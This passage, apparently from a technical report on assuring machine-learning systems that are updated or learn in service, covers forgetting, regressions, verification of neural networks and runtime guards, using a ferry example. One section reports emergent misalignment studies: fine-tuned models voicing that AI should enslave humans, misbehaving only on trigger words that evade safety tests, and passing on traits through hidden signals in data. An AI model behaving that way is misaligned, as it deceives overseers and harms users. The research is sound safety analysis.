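The usual remedy is replay, which means storing some old examples and mixing them into the new training data. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes robot models that learned ten tasks one after another. Without replay, one model's success rate on earlier tasks dropped by an average of 75 percentage points. With 1,000 stored samples per task, about 20 per cent of the data, it dropped by less than one point. With 2 per cent of the data stored, the large models typically lost 10 to 20 points, and with 0.2 per cent they forgot almost everything. A few steps of retraining restored lost skills, so the networks had evidently kept some of the underlying knowledge. Retraining does not protect a passenger who boards before the developers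 notice the loss.

Mixing in old kinds of data doesn't always preserve a model's earlier abilities. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that a general vision-language model's score on a test of visual understanding fell from 88.87 per cent to 0.04 per cent after training on robot movements. Training on an equal mixture of robot data and general questions about images did not prevent the decline. Because the test consists of yes-or-no questions, guessing would score far above zero, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

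Replay also protects only what developers chose to store. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, simulated a series of updates to two driving planners, networks that choose a car's path from a list of the objects around it. They trained the planners on seven groups of recorded traffic scenes in turn and kept an eighth group for testing only. With replay, one planner forgot little of the seven groups, but on the eighth, the average distance between its planned path and the recorded one grew from 4.7 metres to 7.9. More than half of this increase appeared at the first update, before replay had begun, and some of it may come from a change in how the researchers averaged the weights. Even so, a developer who tested only on the seven groups would have missed the increase.

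### New errors in a version that is better on average

An update can introduce new errors even if it corrects more than it introduces. A case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is called a negative flip. Suppose the ferry's old camera system missed 10 kayaks out of 10,000 and the new one misses 6. The new system is better overall, but if the old one found 4 of those 6, the shore operator now has to watch for misses that the old one didn't make.

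Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, measured this in image classifiers. The old network had learned 500 categories, and the new, larger one had learned 1,000. On images from the original 500 categories, the error rate fell from 25.55 to 22.32 per cent. Yet for 6.14 per cent of those images, the old network was right and the new one was wrong.

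Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found the same in published language models. Qwen2 answered 999 of 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions correctly, and its successor, Qwen2.5, answered 1,245 correctly. Qwen2.5 correctly answered 520 questions that Qwen2 had missed, but missed 274 that Qwen2 had answered correctly. The table shows both studies on the same scale.

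| Update and task | Gain in accuracy, percentage points | Formerly right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, difficult multiple-choice questions | 8.2 | 27.4% |
| Qwen2 to 2.5, short programming exercises | 8.5 | 11.7% |
| Image classifier, original categories | 3.2 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2 to 2.5, school mathematics | 9.2 | 4.2% |

The first row probably exaggerates the problem. The old model got only a third of those questions right and had to answer without writing out its working, so some of the 274 lost answers must have been lucky guesses. Flips were rarest in school mathematics, where the old model was already right about four times out of five. A camera system that finds 999 of every 1,000 kayaks would presumably have far fewer flips, but each one could injure somebody.

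In the driving study, Li and colleagues updated one of their planners in 12 separate runs and tested each result on 56 simulated scenarios. Across all the runs, 146 outcomes went from pass to fail and 56 from fail to pass. Some of these changes are noise, since pairs of runs that differed only in their random starting point disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios, but every run lost more passes than it gained.

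In 6 of the 12 runs, the updated planner's paths were closer than the original's to what human drivers had done in the recordings, so a developer who tested only on recorded data could have mistaken those updates for improvements. When the updated planner drove the simulated car itself, it did worse than the original in all 12 runs. Comparing outputs on recorded data is easy and did reveal the worst collapses in this study, but it could not show that an update was safe to release.

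Training methods can reduce the number of flips. The best method of Ricci and colleagues, which trains the new network to keep the old one's margin of confidence on the original categories, cut flips from 6.14 per cent to 3.49 per cent. Predicting which cases will flip is harder. Sheng and Lu tried the model's confidence and several measures of how far its outputs had moved, and none was best for every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of cases back to the old model, which clearly improved accuracy in only one of three trials, by 1.8 points.

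### Unrepresentative or faulty field data

Systems that learn in service have to learn from whatever situations they encounter. In the driving study, training on one of the seven groups of scenes, labelled "stationary", harmed performance far more than training on the others. The second planner passed 48 of the 56 scenarios before any updates, but only 22 after a series of updates that ended with this group. With replay, it passed 49.

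The order of the updates mattered too. When another group followed the harmful one, the next update largely undid the damage. The planner's overall driving score, originally 0.82, ended at 0.32 when "stationary" came last and at 0.78 when it came first. An inspector who tested only the final version when "stationary" came first would have found a slight decline and missed the much worse version before it. If each version had been on the road, the inspector would have had to test every one to catch the bad one. Li and colleagues caution that the collapse may depend partly on their training recipe, which left out a weight-averaging step that the planner's original developers used.

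Developers also add data to correct a known fault. Foretellix points out that without a lot of testing, developers can't be sure they have removed the whole fault. For example, after retraining on images of kayaks in glare, the camera system might detect red kayaks but still miss green ones.

### Learning from the system's own actions

A system that learns in service also influences the data it learns from. Suppose the ferry's braking rule learns online and, as before, loses points only for delays and collisions. It starts by braking when an approaching kayak is 20 metres away, well before the 15-metre limit. Because it brakes in time, it has no collisions and loses points only for delays. If each week without a collision moves the braking point half a metre closer to the kayak, the ferry will be braking at 14.5 metres after 11 weeks, and nothing in its records will have shown that this is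 too late.

In *Softwaretechnische Absicherung intelligenter Systeme im Fahrzeug*, a German paper on car software, Rumpe, Berger and Krahn (2014) conclude from this kind of problem that adaptation can at most make essential driving functions less reliable. They accept that adaptive software could in principle learn to avoid failures, but argue that these functions should not fail in the first place, so the software has no failures to learn from. This goes too far, because developers can also penalise near misses. That would stop the braking point from creeping forward, provided that the sensors noticed the kayak.

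Further training can reinforce a system's errors. If a camera system that detects kayaks is trained on its own outputs, each kayak it missed is labeled as empty water, and the system learns to miss similar kayaks more consistently.

A model's own output can also be good training material. Garg and colleagues used it to repair the forgetting described above. They let the original robot model attempt a range of familiar tasks, threw out the recordings in which it did something unsafe or never approached the right object, and mixed the rest with demonstrations of new tasks. The success rate on the ten old tasks rose from 16.6 to 70.6 per cent. Unlike in the ferry's loop, someone filtered the recordings, and they all came from a frozen copy of the original model, so errors could not build up from one round to the next.

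### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful ones its developers did not intend, to 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code. Some answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent. This effect, called emergent misalignment, also occurs in other model families and with other training data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky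 financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent.

People reading the training data might not have foreseen the broad misalignment, since it did not appear when Betley and colleagues used the same insecure code but added a request for it, for example for teaching purposes. Common safety tests might also have missed the misalignment, because the altered models typically still refused openly harmful requests. Some models misbehaved only when the question contained a trigger, such as a certain word. Stopping training early was not a simple solution either, because the models did not learn the task and become misaligned at clearly separate stages.

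Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the measured rate changes substantially depending on which judge or threshold is used to score the same answers. The paper adds that existing safety benchmarks score a model at a single point in time, so they cannot separate what an update changed from what was there before.

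Two studies bear on the third step of the argument. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a pattern in a model's activations, the numbers inside it while it runs, that is present before the harmful training starts. Suppressing this pattern in the activations throughout training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, but removing it from the weight updates reduced the rate only to 26.6 per cent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that activations recorded before the training could partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers after it. So the effects of an update are partly predictable, but these predictions come from running the model rather than reading its weights, and they don't give an upper limit on how badly it could behave.

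Misalignment can also spread through data that look harmless. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. Researchers removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. A company that trains new models on the output of old ones could therefore pass on a fault that inspectors would not see in the data.

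These experiments all concern text, so they don't show that a ferry's camera network would change in the same way. However, many robot models are now built on language models.

### When a small update means a small change

Developers may object that a minor update doesn't need a full review. If w in the braking rule goes from 0.070 to 0.071, a ferry moving at 4 m/s starts braking at 56.3 metres instead of 57.1, and nobody would delay a release for that.

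For safety, an update is small if it changes few of the system's outputs. Suppose the camera system reports a kayak whenever its score is above 0.5, and an update can change the score by at most 0.02 on any image. Then the report can change only for images that scored between 0.48 and 0.52 before the update. If very few images in the operational design domain score in that range, the update will change very few reports.

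Small changes in the weights don't guarantee small changes in the output. In a network of 50 layers that only multiply and add, raising every weight by 1 per cent multiplies the output by 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64. Real networks often include steps that dampen this growth, but a reviewer can't assume that they do for every image. Classifications flip most often near the threshold, but Ricci and colleagues note that in extreme cases flips also affect images that the old network classified with high confidence.

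Changing few weights does not guarantee it either. The planner that went from 48 passes to 22 had kept all of its original weights, and the researchers had trained only small added modules equal to 0.61 per cent of its size. In that series, training every weight did less damage, leaving 37 passes.

Developers can measure how much the outputs change on a sample of images, but they can't be certain that the result holds for other images. Sheng and Lu also cite two studies from 2025 with conflicting findings on whether one common measure of output change reliably predicts forgetting. For some networks, a mathematical proof can set a limit on how much the outputs change. Without such a proof, a "small" change is small only in the work it took, and developers still have to test how it affected the ferry.

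### Freezing the weights

A reader of Winfield's post objected that an aircraft does not have to learn in flight, because its developers can retrain it on the ground and freeze each release. Winfield agreed that this solves the learning problem but not the black box problem.

Freezing the weights removes the second step of the argument for as long as the release lasts, but it doesn't make the next release safer. The studies of forgetting, negative flips and misalignment all compared fixed versions before and after training, as a company that freezes its weights would. Freezing gives someone a chance to find these problems and refuse the update.

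Freezing the system between releases makes it slower to adapt. Suppose a hire company brings pedal boats to the canal in June and the ferry's next release is due in October. At five encounters a day, the ferry will meet pedal boats about 600 times by then, though its camera system has never trained on them. A system that learned online might have adapted within a week. The ferry's developers can easily lower its speed until the new version is ready. Freezing is a bigger problem where conditions change quickly and slowing down doesn't help, for instance when a robot has to adjust its grip to a worn part within minutes.

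### Learning only a few numbers

One compromise is to let the system learn in service, but only within limits that reviewers have checked. Rumpe and colleagues distinguish between software that learns simple numbers and software that learns complex structures. If the software learns only simple numbers, engineers can validate it over the whole range of values with fairly ordinary methods. A separate function can then reset any number that leaves the range.

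For the ferry, developers could allow w to vary only between 0.05 and 0.10. Since braking starts at v/w metres, a ferry moving at 4 m/s would start to brake between 40 and 80 metres, whatever it learned. That whole range is well above 15 metres. After repeating the calculation for other speeds, the reviewer has covered every version that learning could produce, and the third step of the argument no longer applies.

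This works because there is one number and a simple formula. Testing every combination of ten settings per number would take 1,000 tests for three numbers and 10 billion for ten. The modules that damaged the driving planner were only 0.61 per cent of its size but contained about 37,000 weights. So the limit has to be a handful of numbers, because even a small percentage of a large network can be too many to test.

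Rumpe and colleagues point out that a complex structure, such as a growing store of learned cases, can use up memory or slow the system until it reacts correctly but too late. They recommend capping the store's size or having the system forget old cases. Usually, though, nobody can define a permitted range for a complex structure or write a function that detects when it has gone wrong.

### A frozen ferry on a changing canal

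Even if the weights never change, the evidence can go out of date. In another test, Garg and colleagues took the robot model that had succeeded in 90.8 per cent of attempts and, without training it further, changed only the view from its head camera. Its success rate fell to 51.6 per cent. Fernández Llorca and colleagues list new lighting, viewpoints and backgrounds as typical reasons vision systems fail to recognise objects. On the ferry, a maintenance crew could cause such a shift by remounting a camera at a slightly different angle.

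The people around a system also change. Rumpe and colleagues note that users learn to avoid the actions that set off a software fault, so the same software may fail less often over time. Changes in behavior can also increase risk. For example, kayakers who discover that the ferry always stops for them may start crossing closer to its bow.

Sometimes the requirement itself goes out of date. The 15-metre limit assumed kayaks approaching at 1.5 m/s. Suppose electric boards that travel at 4 m/s become popular. During the 3.5 seconds the ferry needs to stop, such a board covers 14 metres, and during the half-second delay the gap shrinks by another 4. Together with the ferry's own stopping distance, the limit is now

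7 + 14 + 4 = 25 metres.

A frozen rule that brakes at 20 metres is no longer safe, but it still passes every test written for the old limit. Somebody has to notice the boards and recalculate the limit, which is a matter of validation.

*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of American workshops, concludes that assurance depends on its context and is "not once and for all", because the surroundings of autonomous systems evolve and may change abruptly. Since this conclusion does not mention learning, the first step of the argument should be that evidence concerns one version *in one set of conditions*. The conditions can change even if the version does not, so a system that never learns also needs continuous verification. Learning adds a second source of change, but it is easier to schedule around because developers know when they install an update. Nobody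 tells them when conditions change, for example when visitors start hiring electric boards.

### Checks before each change and periodic checks

When a check has to happen depends on whether reviewers have already covered what the next change could do.

| Kind of learning | When to check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None: the weights stay frozen | Periodically, and after any known change in equipment, traffic or users | Only the conditions can change |
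| Offline retraining of an opaque network | Before each release | Forgetting and new errors can follow any update |
| Online learning of a few numbers within a validated range | Once for the whole range, then periodically | Reviewers have covered every version, but only for the present conditions |
| Online learning in an opaque network that could cause a hazard | Before each change takes effect | A harmful version may be in service for only a short time |
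| Online learning in a component that cannot cause a hazard | Periodically | Errors cost money or comfort |

A program that predicts how many passengers will be waiting is an example of the last row. It can learn without restriction, provided that it has no influence on speed or braking and that another part of the ferry enforces the twelve-passenger limit.

Under the fourth row, little of online learning remains. If the camera system adjusted its weights every minute and a check took three days, it would make more than 4,000 further changes before the first was approved. In practice, the developers would let a copy of the network learn while the approved version runs the ferry, and switch to the copy once it passes the check. This is offline retraining with fresher data, and how often the ferry can improve depends mainly on how quickly its developers can repeat the checks.

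## Proving properties of a network and proving them again after an update

A proof can cover every input in a given range, not only the inputs somebody tested. After an update to the network, developers may be able to reuse much of the proof instead of starting again.

### What a proof covers

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, write the safety property of a network as

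∀x ∈ D_in : f(x) ∈ D_out

In words, for every input x in the set D_in, the output f(x) lies in the set D_out. f is the network with its weights fixed, and D_out contains the outputs the developers consider safe.

The one-weight braking rule makes a simple example. The ferry brakes if the score v − w·d is above zero. Suppose the developers want to prove that it brakes at every speed from 3.9 to 4.1 m/s when the nearest object is anywhere from 48 to 52 metres ahead. There are infinitely many combinations, but the score is lowest at the lowest speed and the greatest distance. With w = 0.07 it is

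3.9 − 0.07 × 52 = 0.26.

The highest score is 0.74, at 4.1 m/s and 48 metres. Every score in the range lies between these interval bounds, so the ferry always brakes.

Suppose retraining then raises w to 0.078. The lowest score is now 3.9 − 0.078 × 52 = −0.156, so the property is false. A speed of 3.9 m/s with a kayak at 52 metres is a counterexample, a specific input that breaks the property. The original proof's conclusion still holds after any update that keeps w below 3.9/52 = 0.075.

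The usefulness of a proof depends on the property it proves. With w = 0 the ferry would brake whenever it moved, and the property would still hold. The developers could add a second property, that at the same speeds the ferry does not brake for anything 80 metres away or more. This requires 4.1 − 80w to be zero or less, so w must be at least 0.05125. Both properties hold if w is at least 0.05125 and less than 0.075.

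### From one weight to a network

Interval bounds are exact for this rule because each input appears in the formula only once. In a network, the same input affects the output by many routes, and interval bounds treat the routes as unrelated. Cheng and Yan show the effect with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1.1:

n₁ = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂)
n₂ = max(0, x₂ − 2x₁)
n₃ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
n₄ = max(0, 2n₁ + 2n₂ − n₃)

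The step that replaces negative numbers with zero is called a ReLU. Taken separately, n₁ and n₂ can each reach 3.1 and n₃ can be zero, so the interval bound for n₄ is 12.4. The true maximum is 6.2 because n₁ and n₂ cannot both be large. A large n₁ needs a high x₁ and a low x₂, while a large n₂ needs the opposite. If the safe limit for n₄ were 12, interval bounds would raise a false alarm.

Constraint solving avoids false alarms. The developers give a solver all the formulas and ask for inputs that make n₄ at least 12. If the solver shows that none exist, the property holds. The search can be slow because each ReLU can either pass its number on or output zero, and with 300 of them there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) note in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm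 is fast in every case.

Bound propagation is much faster. It bounds the values in the network one layer at a time, using intervals or tighter shapes that keep some of the relationships between units. Any property it proves is true, but it can fail to prove some properties that hold.

Most modern verifiers use branch and bound, which combines the two ideas. When the bounds are too loose, the verifier picks a ReLU and considers its two cases separately. In the small network, it can split on n₁. If n₁ is zero, n₄ is at most 2 × 3.1 = 6.2. Otherwise x₁ is at least 2x₂, which keeps n₂ at 1.5 or below, so n₄ is at most 2 × 3.1 + 2 × 1.5 = 9.2. Both bounds are under 12, which completes the proof. In larger networks, the verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

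### From aircraft advice to image classifiers

Aircraft collision avoidance was an early test of these methods. The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and output a turn advisory. Each of the 45 networks has 300 units and about 13,000 weights. Researchers wrote ten properties for the networks. Checking one property on one network originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some checks never finished.

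*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools have now settled all 186 of these checks, with a limit of about two minutes per check. The tools proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition, proving 1,982 properties and finding 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on five sets of questions.

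| Networks | Weights in each | Proved | Counterexample | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of image | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Factors other than size evidently also make networks hard to verify. The tool settled every question about VGG16 but left more than a third of those about transformers unsettled, although the transformers are about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, contain non-linear steps that are more complicated than ReLUs. The questions also differed, and some of those about VGG16 allowed only a single pixel to change. The tools had an average of 20 minutes for each VGG16 question,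 compared with 100 seconds for each transformer question. The proposers had also removed the easiest transformer questions. The success rates therefore apply to particular sets of questions and can't be used to predict how often a verifier would succeed on the ferry's camera system.

Verifiers are also software, and they sometimes give incorrect answers. α,β-CROWN gave one, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. But the people who proposed these questions had excluded almost all those with counterexamples, so Ladner and colleagues warn that the set may not reveal whether a tool reports false proofs. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions with no incorrect answers. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The organisers eventually want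 to require every tool to write out its proofs so that a separate program can check them.

Rounding can also undermine a proof, because many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic while the computer that runs it rounds its results. An input very close to the boundary can therefore be proved safe and still be unsafe in operation. Developers can guard against this by proving the property with a margin, for instance that the braking score is above 0.01 rather than just above zero.

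### Proofs for a control loop

To prove that the ferry stops in time, the developers need a model of how it moves as well as a proof that it brakes at 50 metres. Each braking command changes the speed and the distance, which are the rule's next inputs.

With such a model, they can calculate every state the ferry could reach, one step at a time. Suppose the kayak is approaching at anything up to 1.5 m/s and the brake takes half a second to respond. A distance of 48 to 52 metres becomes a distance of between

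48 − 0.5 × 5.6 = 45.2 and 52 − 0.5 × 3.9 = 50.05 metres.

The range has grown from 4 metres to 4.85 in half a second. Over many steps, such bounds can become too loose to prove anything, although better methods slow the growth.

Another approach proves safety without a time limit. The developers define a set of states, then prove that no state in the set breaks the safety requirement and that the controller never takes the system out of the set. A ferry that starts in the set therefore stays safe indefinitely. Often a second network, called a safety certificate, defines the set. The competition had 12 questions of this kind, about systems with two to six state variables, and three tools settled them all.

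Such a proof depends on how motion is modeled. For another set of questions about whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable, the top two tools proved 68 properties and found counterexamples to the other 12. The proposers had replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them, which made verification easier. The proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that approximation is accurate.

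### Reusing a proof after an update

Cheng and Yan wanted to avoid repeating a whole proof whenever developers fine-tuned a driving network or had to cover new inputs. Their main method keeps the bounds that the original proof calculated for each layer. After an update, the verifier checks that any values within one layer's old bounds still produce values within the next layer's old bounds. If every layer passes, the output is still safe, even if all the weights have changed.

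In the small network above, suppose n₄ must stay below 13, and an update raises both of n₄'s input weights from 2 to 2.05. The stored upper bounds for n₁ and n₂ are both 3.1, so n₄ is at most 2.05 × 3.1 + 2.05 × 3.1 = 12.71. The property still holds, and the verifier did not have to recompute the bounds for n₁ and n₂ from the inputs.

Covering new inputs can take even less work. If the developers extend the ferry's distance range from 52 to 53 metres with w = 0.07, the score can fall by at most 0.07 over the extra metre, so a score that was at least 0.26 is now at least 0.19. Cheng and Yan use the same reasoning for networks, with a Lipschitz constant that limits how fast the output can change as the inputs change.

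They tested their approach on a one-tenth-scale model car that followed a track by camera. When they enlarged the input range, rechecking took 0.16 to 5.27 per cent of the original verification time. After fine-tuning, it took 4.19 to 37.52 per cent, provided the checks ran in parallel. At those rates, renewing a three-day proof after fine-tuning would take 3 to 27 hours.

These figures come from four cases in which the property still held. If a layer's values leave the old bounds, the verifier has to calculate new bounds and carry them forward through the network until they fit inside a later layer's old bounds. In the worst case they never fit, and none of the old proof can be reused. The proofs also left out the car's convolutional layers, which turn the image into more abstract features, because the tools of the time could not handle them. Instead, the proofs covered ranges of feature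 values recorded on the track, with no guarantee about which images produce such values.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses the tree of cases from branch and bound instead of the bounds. IVAN starts with the cases into which the old proof divided the problem and calculates new bounds for each. It also removes splits that had helped little. In the paper's small illustration, a proof from scratch needs nine bound calculations, reusing the tree needs five, and also removing a poor split needs three. If an old case can no longer be proved, the verifier splits it further, so an unhelpful tree slows verification but does not produce a false proof.

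IVAN was on average 2.4 times faster than starting again for small image classifiers and 3.8 times faster for the ACAS Xu networks, and at best 43 times faster. Ugare and colleagues point out that changes to a conventional program are often local, while most network updates alter weights across one or many layers. They proved that the tree stays the same if the weights change little enough, and found that it often stays similar after larger changes, such as rounding the weights to fit a smaller computer.

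According to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), such methods rely on the two networks having the same architecture and similar weights. If the ferry's developers added a layer, or retrained the network from a new random start, the old tree would offer little or no guidance.

Other forms of reuse have brought smaller gains. Elsaleh and colleagues record combinations of ReLU cases that the verifier has found impossible, so that it can skip them when answering a narrower version of the same question. This made verification up to 1.9 times faster, but the record is valid only while the network stays unchanged.

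Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied templates, which are ranges of values at a middle layer that a verifier has already proved safe. If a new question leads to values inside a template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. In a slightly simplified form of their model,

speed-up = 1 / (1 + c − ρ·(L − k)/L),

where L is the number of layers, k is the layer with the templates, ρ is the share of questions that match one, and c is the cost of making and searching the templates, as a fraction of the normal verification time. Take seven layers, templates after the second, and c = 0.1. If half the questions match, verification is 1.35 times faster. If only a tenth match, the result is 0.97, so the templates slow it down slightly.

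Das and colleagues observed slowdowns when using templates. A template broad enough to match many questions must allow for every ReLU that could be either active or inactive in any of them, which makes its bounds too loose to prove anything. Their tool uses templates only when it predicts they will help. On average, it was just 1.13 times faster than the earlier way of using templates.

Developers can also prove a limit on how far the new network's output can differ from the old one's. *Reference-Tail Trust* (2026) lists this method, differential verification, among ways to check an update before release, and notes that it works for any fixed pair of networks. If w goes from 0.070 to 0.071, the ferry's score changes by at most 0.001 × 52 = 0.052 within the proved range. The old score was at least 0.26, so the new one is at least 0.208 and the ferry still brakes.

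### Proving a range of weights in advance

The condition that w must stay below 0.075 covers future updates. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and Sosnin (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, extend this idea to whole networks. They look for the largest connected region of weights in which every network satisfies a given property. If training moves the weights outside this region, their method moves them back. The guarantee does not depend on the training data or the learning algorithm.

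For the ferry, this limit would have stopped w just below 0.075, instead of letting the winter of barge examples push it up to 0.09. The ferry would still brake for a kayak at 50 metres, but it would also brake for the barge at 45 metres, against the captain's wishes. A proved range can therefore prevent useful learning as well as harmful learning.

*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same method to controllers that keep learning by reinforcement. In principle, reviewers could then approve online learning that changes more parameters than the few they can test exhaustively. But according to the paper, interval bounds become looser in deeper networks, which limits the size of the region that developers can prove safe. A very small region may leave the controller almost no room to learn.

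Verifying a network for a range of weights is also harder in theory than verifying it for fixed weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that for ReLU networks the problem is ∀ℝ-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial conditions holds for all real numbers. Weights that can vary multiply one another from layer to layer, whereas fixed weights leave only linear cases once the ReLUs are split. This is a worst-case result, so useful ranges may still exist for particular networks, but developers can't count on finding them.

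### Properties of images

The braking rule has two inputs with clear meanings, but the camera system's input is an image, and nobody can write a formula for the set of all images that contain a person. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) lists this lack of a formal specification among the reasons why it is hard to prove properties of perception networks, along with the networks' size and the difficulty of modelling a camera and changing light precisely.

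Developers can write a formula for the images close to one photograph, such as a picture of a kayak, and prove that the network still reports a kayak if every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 such properties for a simplified object detector. Each proof relies on a person having labelled the photograph, and the kayak proof wouldn't cover a different kayak or the same one from behind.

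Even these narrow proofs often fail. Ladner and colleagues report results for classifiers trained specifically to be easy to verify. One sorted small pictures into ten categories and got 83.5 per cent of them right. For 66 per cent of the pictures, a verifier could prove that the answer stayed right if each pixel changed by up to 2 of its 255 brightness steps. A wider version of the network got 85.4 per cent right, but the verifier could prove only 60.3 per cent of its answers, and 14 per cent of the attempts ran out of time after 1,000 seconds.

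The changes covered by a proof can also be tiny compared with those a camera undergoes in use. One set of 100 properties concerns indoor robots whose cameras shift or turn slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of them, but the movements were roughly a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. Remounting the ferry's camera would move it much further.

A more ambitious approach uses a second network to generate the images. In another set of competition questions, this generator produces road scenes from a chosen distance to a vehicle and four other numbers that vary the surroundings. The verifier checks whether the first network's estimate of the distance is close to the chosen one. The verifier settled 20 of the 21 questions, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The ferry's developers could do the same with a generator of canal scenes. Their proof would cover infinitely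 many pictures, but only those the generator can produce, and somebody would still have to judge whether these resemble the canal.

Păsăreanu and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the camera and its network out of the proof. They studied an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. First they checked that it would stay on the taxiway if the network's estimates were perfect. Then a program worked out the weakest assumption about those estimates that would still keep the aircraft safe, meaning one that excludes no more sequences of estimates than necessary. The assumptions were small enough for people to understand.

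For the ferry, such an assumption might limit how long the camera system takes to report an object. At 4 m/s and with w = 0.07, the rule brakes for any reported object within 57 metres, and it must brake before an approaching kayak is within 15 metres. The gap closes at 5.5 m/s, so the camera system has (57 − 15)/5.5, or about 7.6 seconds, to report the kayak. If the reported distance is accurate, the developers can prove that any camera system that meets this deadline leaves enough time to brake. After retraining the network, they would not have to repeat that proof, but would have to test again whether the new version meets the deadline, or check its reports while the ferry is running.

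## Monitoring and limiting a system while it operates and learns

If the ferry's developers cannot verify a learned component, they can add a guard, which is a small, conventionally written program that checks the component's commands and can override them. They then verify the guard instead of the network. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that this is easier because verification before release has to show that a property holds in all circumstances, while a guard only has to check it in the circumstances that arise. The guard also stays the same when the network's weights change.

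### A guard based on stopping distance

Suppose the ferry has a backup brake that decelerates it at only 0.2 m/s², so that standing passengers keep their footing. The main brake is much harsher and stops the ferry in 7 metres. The stopping distance from speed v with deceleration a is v²/(2a), so from 4 m/s the backup brake needs 16/0.4 = 40 metres. If a moored barge is 50 metres ahead, the margin is 10 metres.

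The guard runs twice a second. Each time, it calculates where the ferry would be half a second later if it followed the learned braking rule, and whether the backup brake could still stop it from there. At a steady 4 m/s, the ferry covers 2 metres between checks. The guard therefore lets the ferry continue while the barge is at least 42 metres away, and applies the backup brake at the first check when the barge is closer than that.

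| Weight w | Learned rule brakes at | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 57 m | Does nothing |
| 0.09 | 44 m | Does nothing |
| 0.12 | 33 m | Brakes between 42 and 40 m |
| 0.60 | 6.7 m | Brakes between 42 and 40 m |

The ferry stops before it reaches the barge, whatever value training gives the weight. This holds if the guard receives the correct speed and distance, the backup brake responds at once and slows the ferry at 0.2 m/s², and the barge doesn't move.

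The last condition matters a lot on this canal because the ferry takes 20 seconds to stop gently, and a kayak approaching at 1.5 m/s covers 30 metres in that time. The ferry then needs 70 metres, so at 50 metres it is 20 metres short instead of having 10 metres to spare. The developers can verify the guard's few lines of code in an afternoon, but they need to examine its assumptions about the canal much more carefully.

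### A monitor with a backup controller

Engineers call the general pattern the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, list its three parts: an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. It was originally meant to let engineers try out new controllers on critical systems and safely update control software while it was running, which is close to what a system that learns in service requires. *GURU* (2026) mentions later uses in flight control and spacecraft.

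The monitor has to switch to the backup while recovery is still possible. For the ferry, the stopping distance determines when that is. A machine that has to keep its balance can't simply brake, so engineers calculate a region of attraction, the set of states from which the backup always brings the machine back to balance. Usually they can prove this only for part of the true region, so the monitor has to switch at the edge of that part, even if the states beyond it are harmless. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this problem by giving a mobile robot several backup controllers and switching between them, which lets the learned controller operate in more states. Their robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

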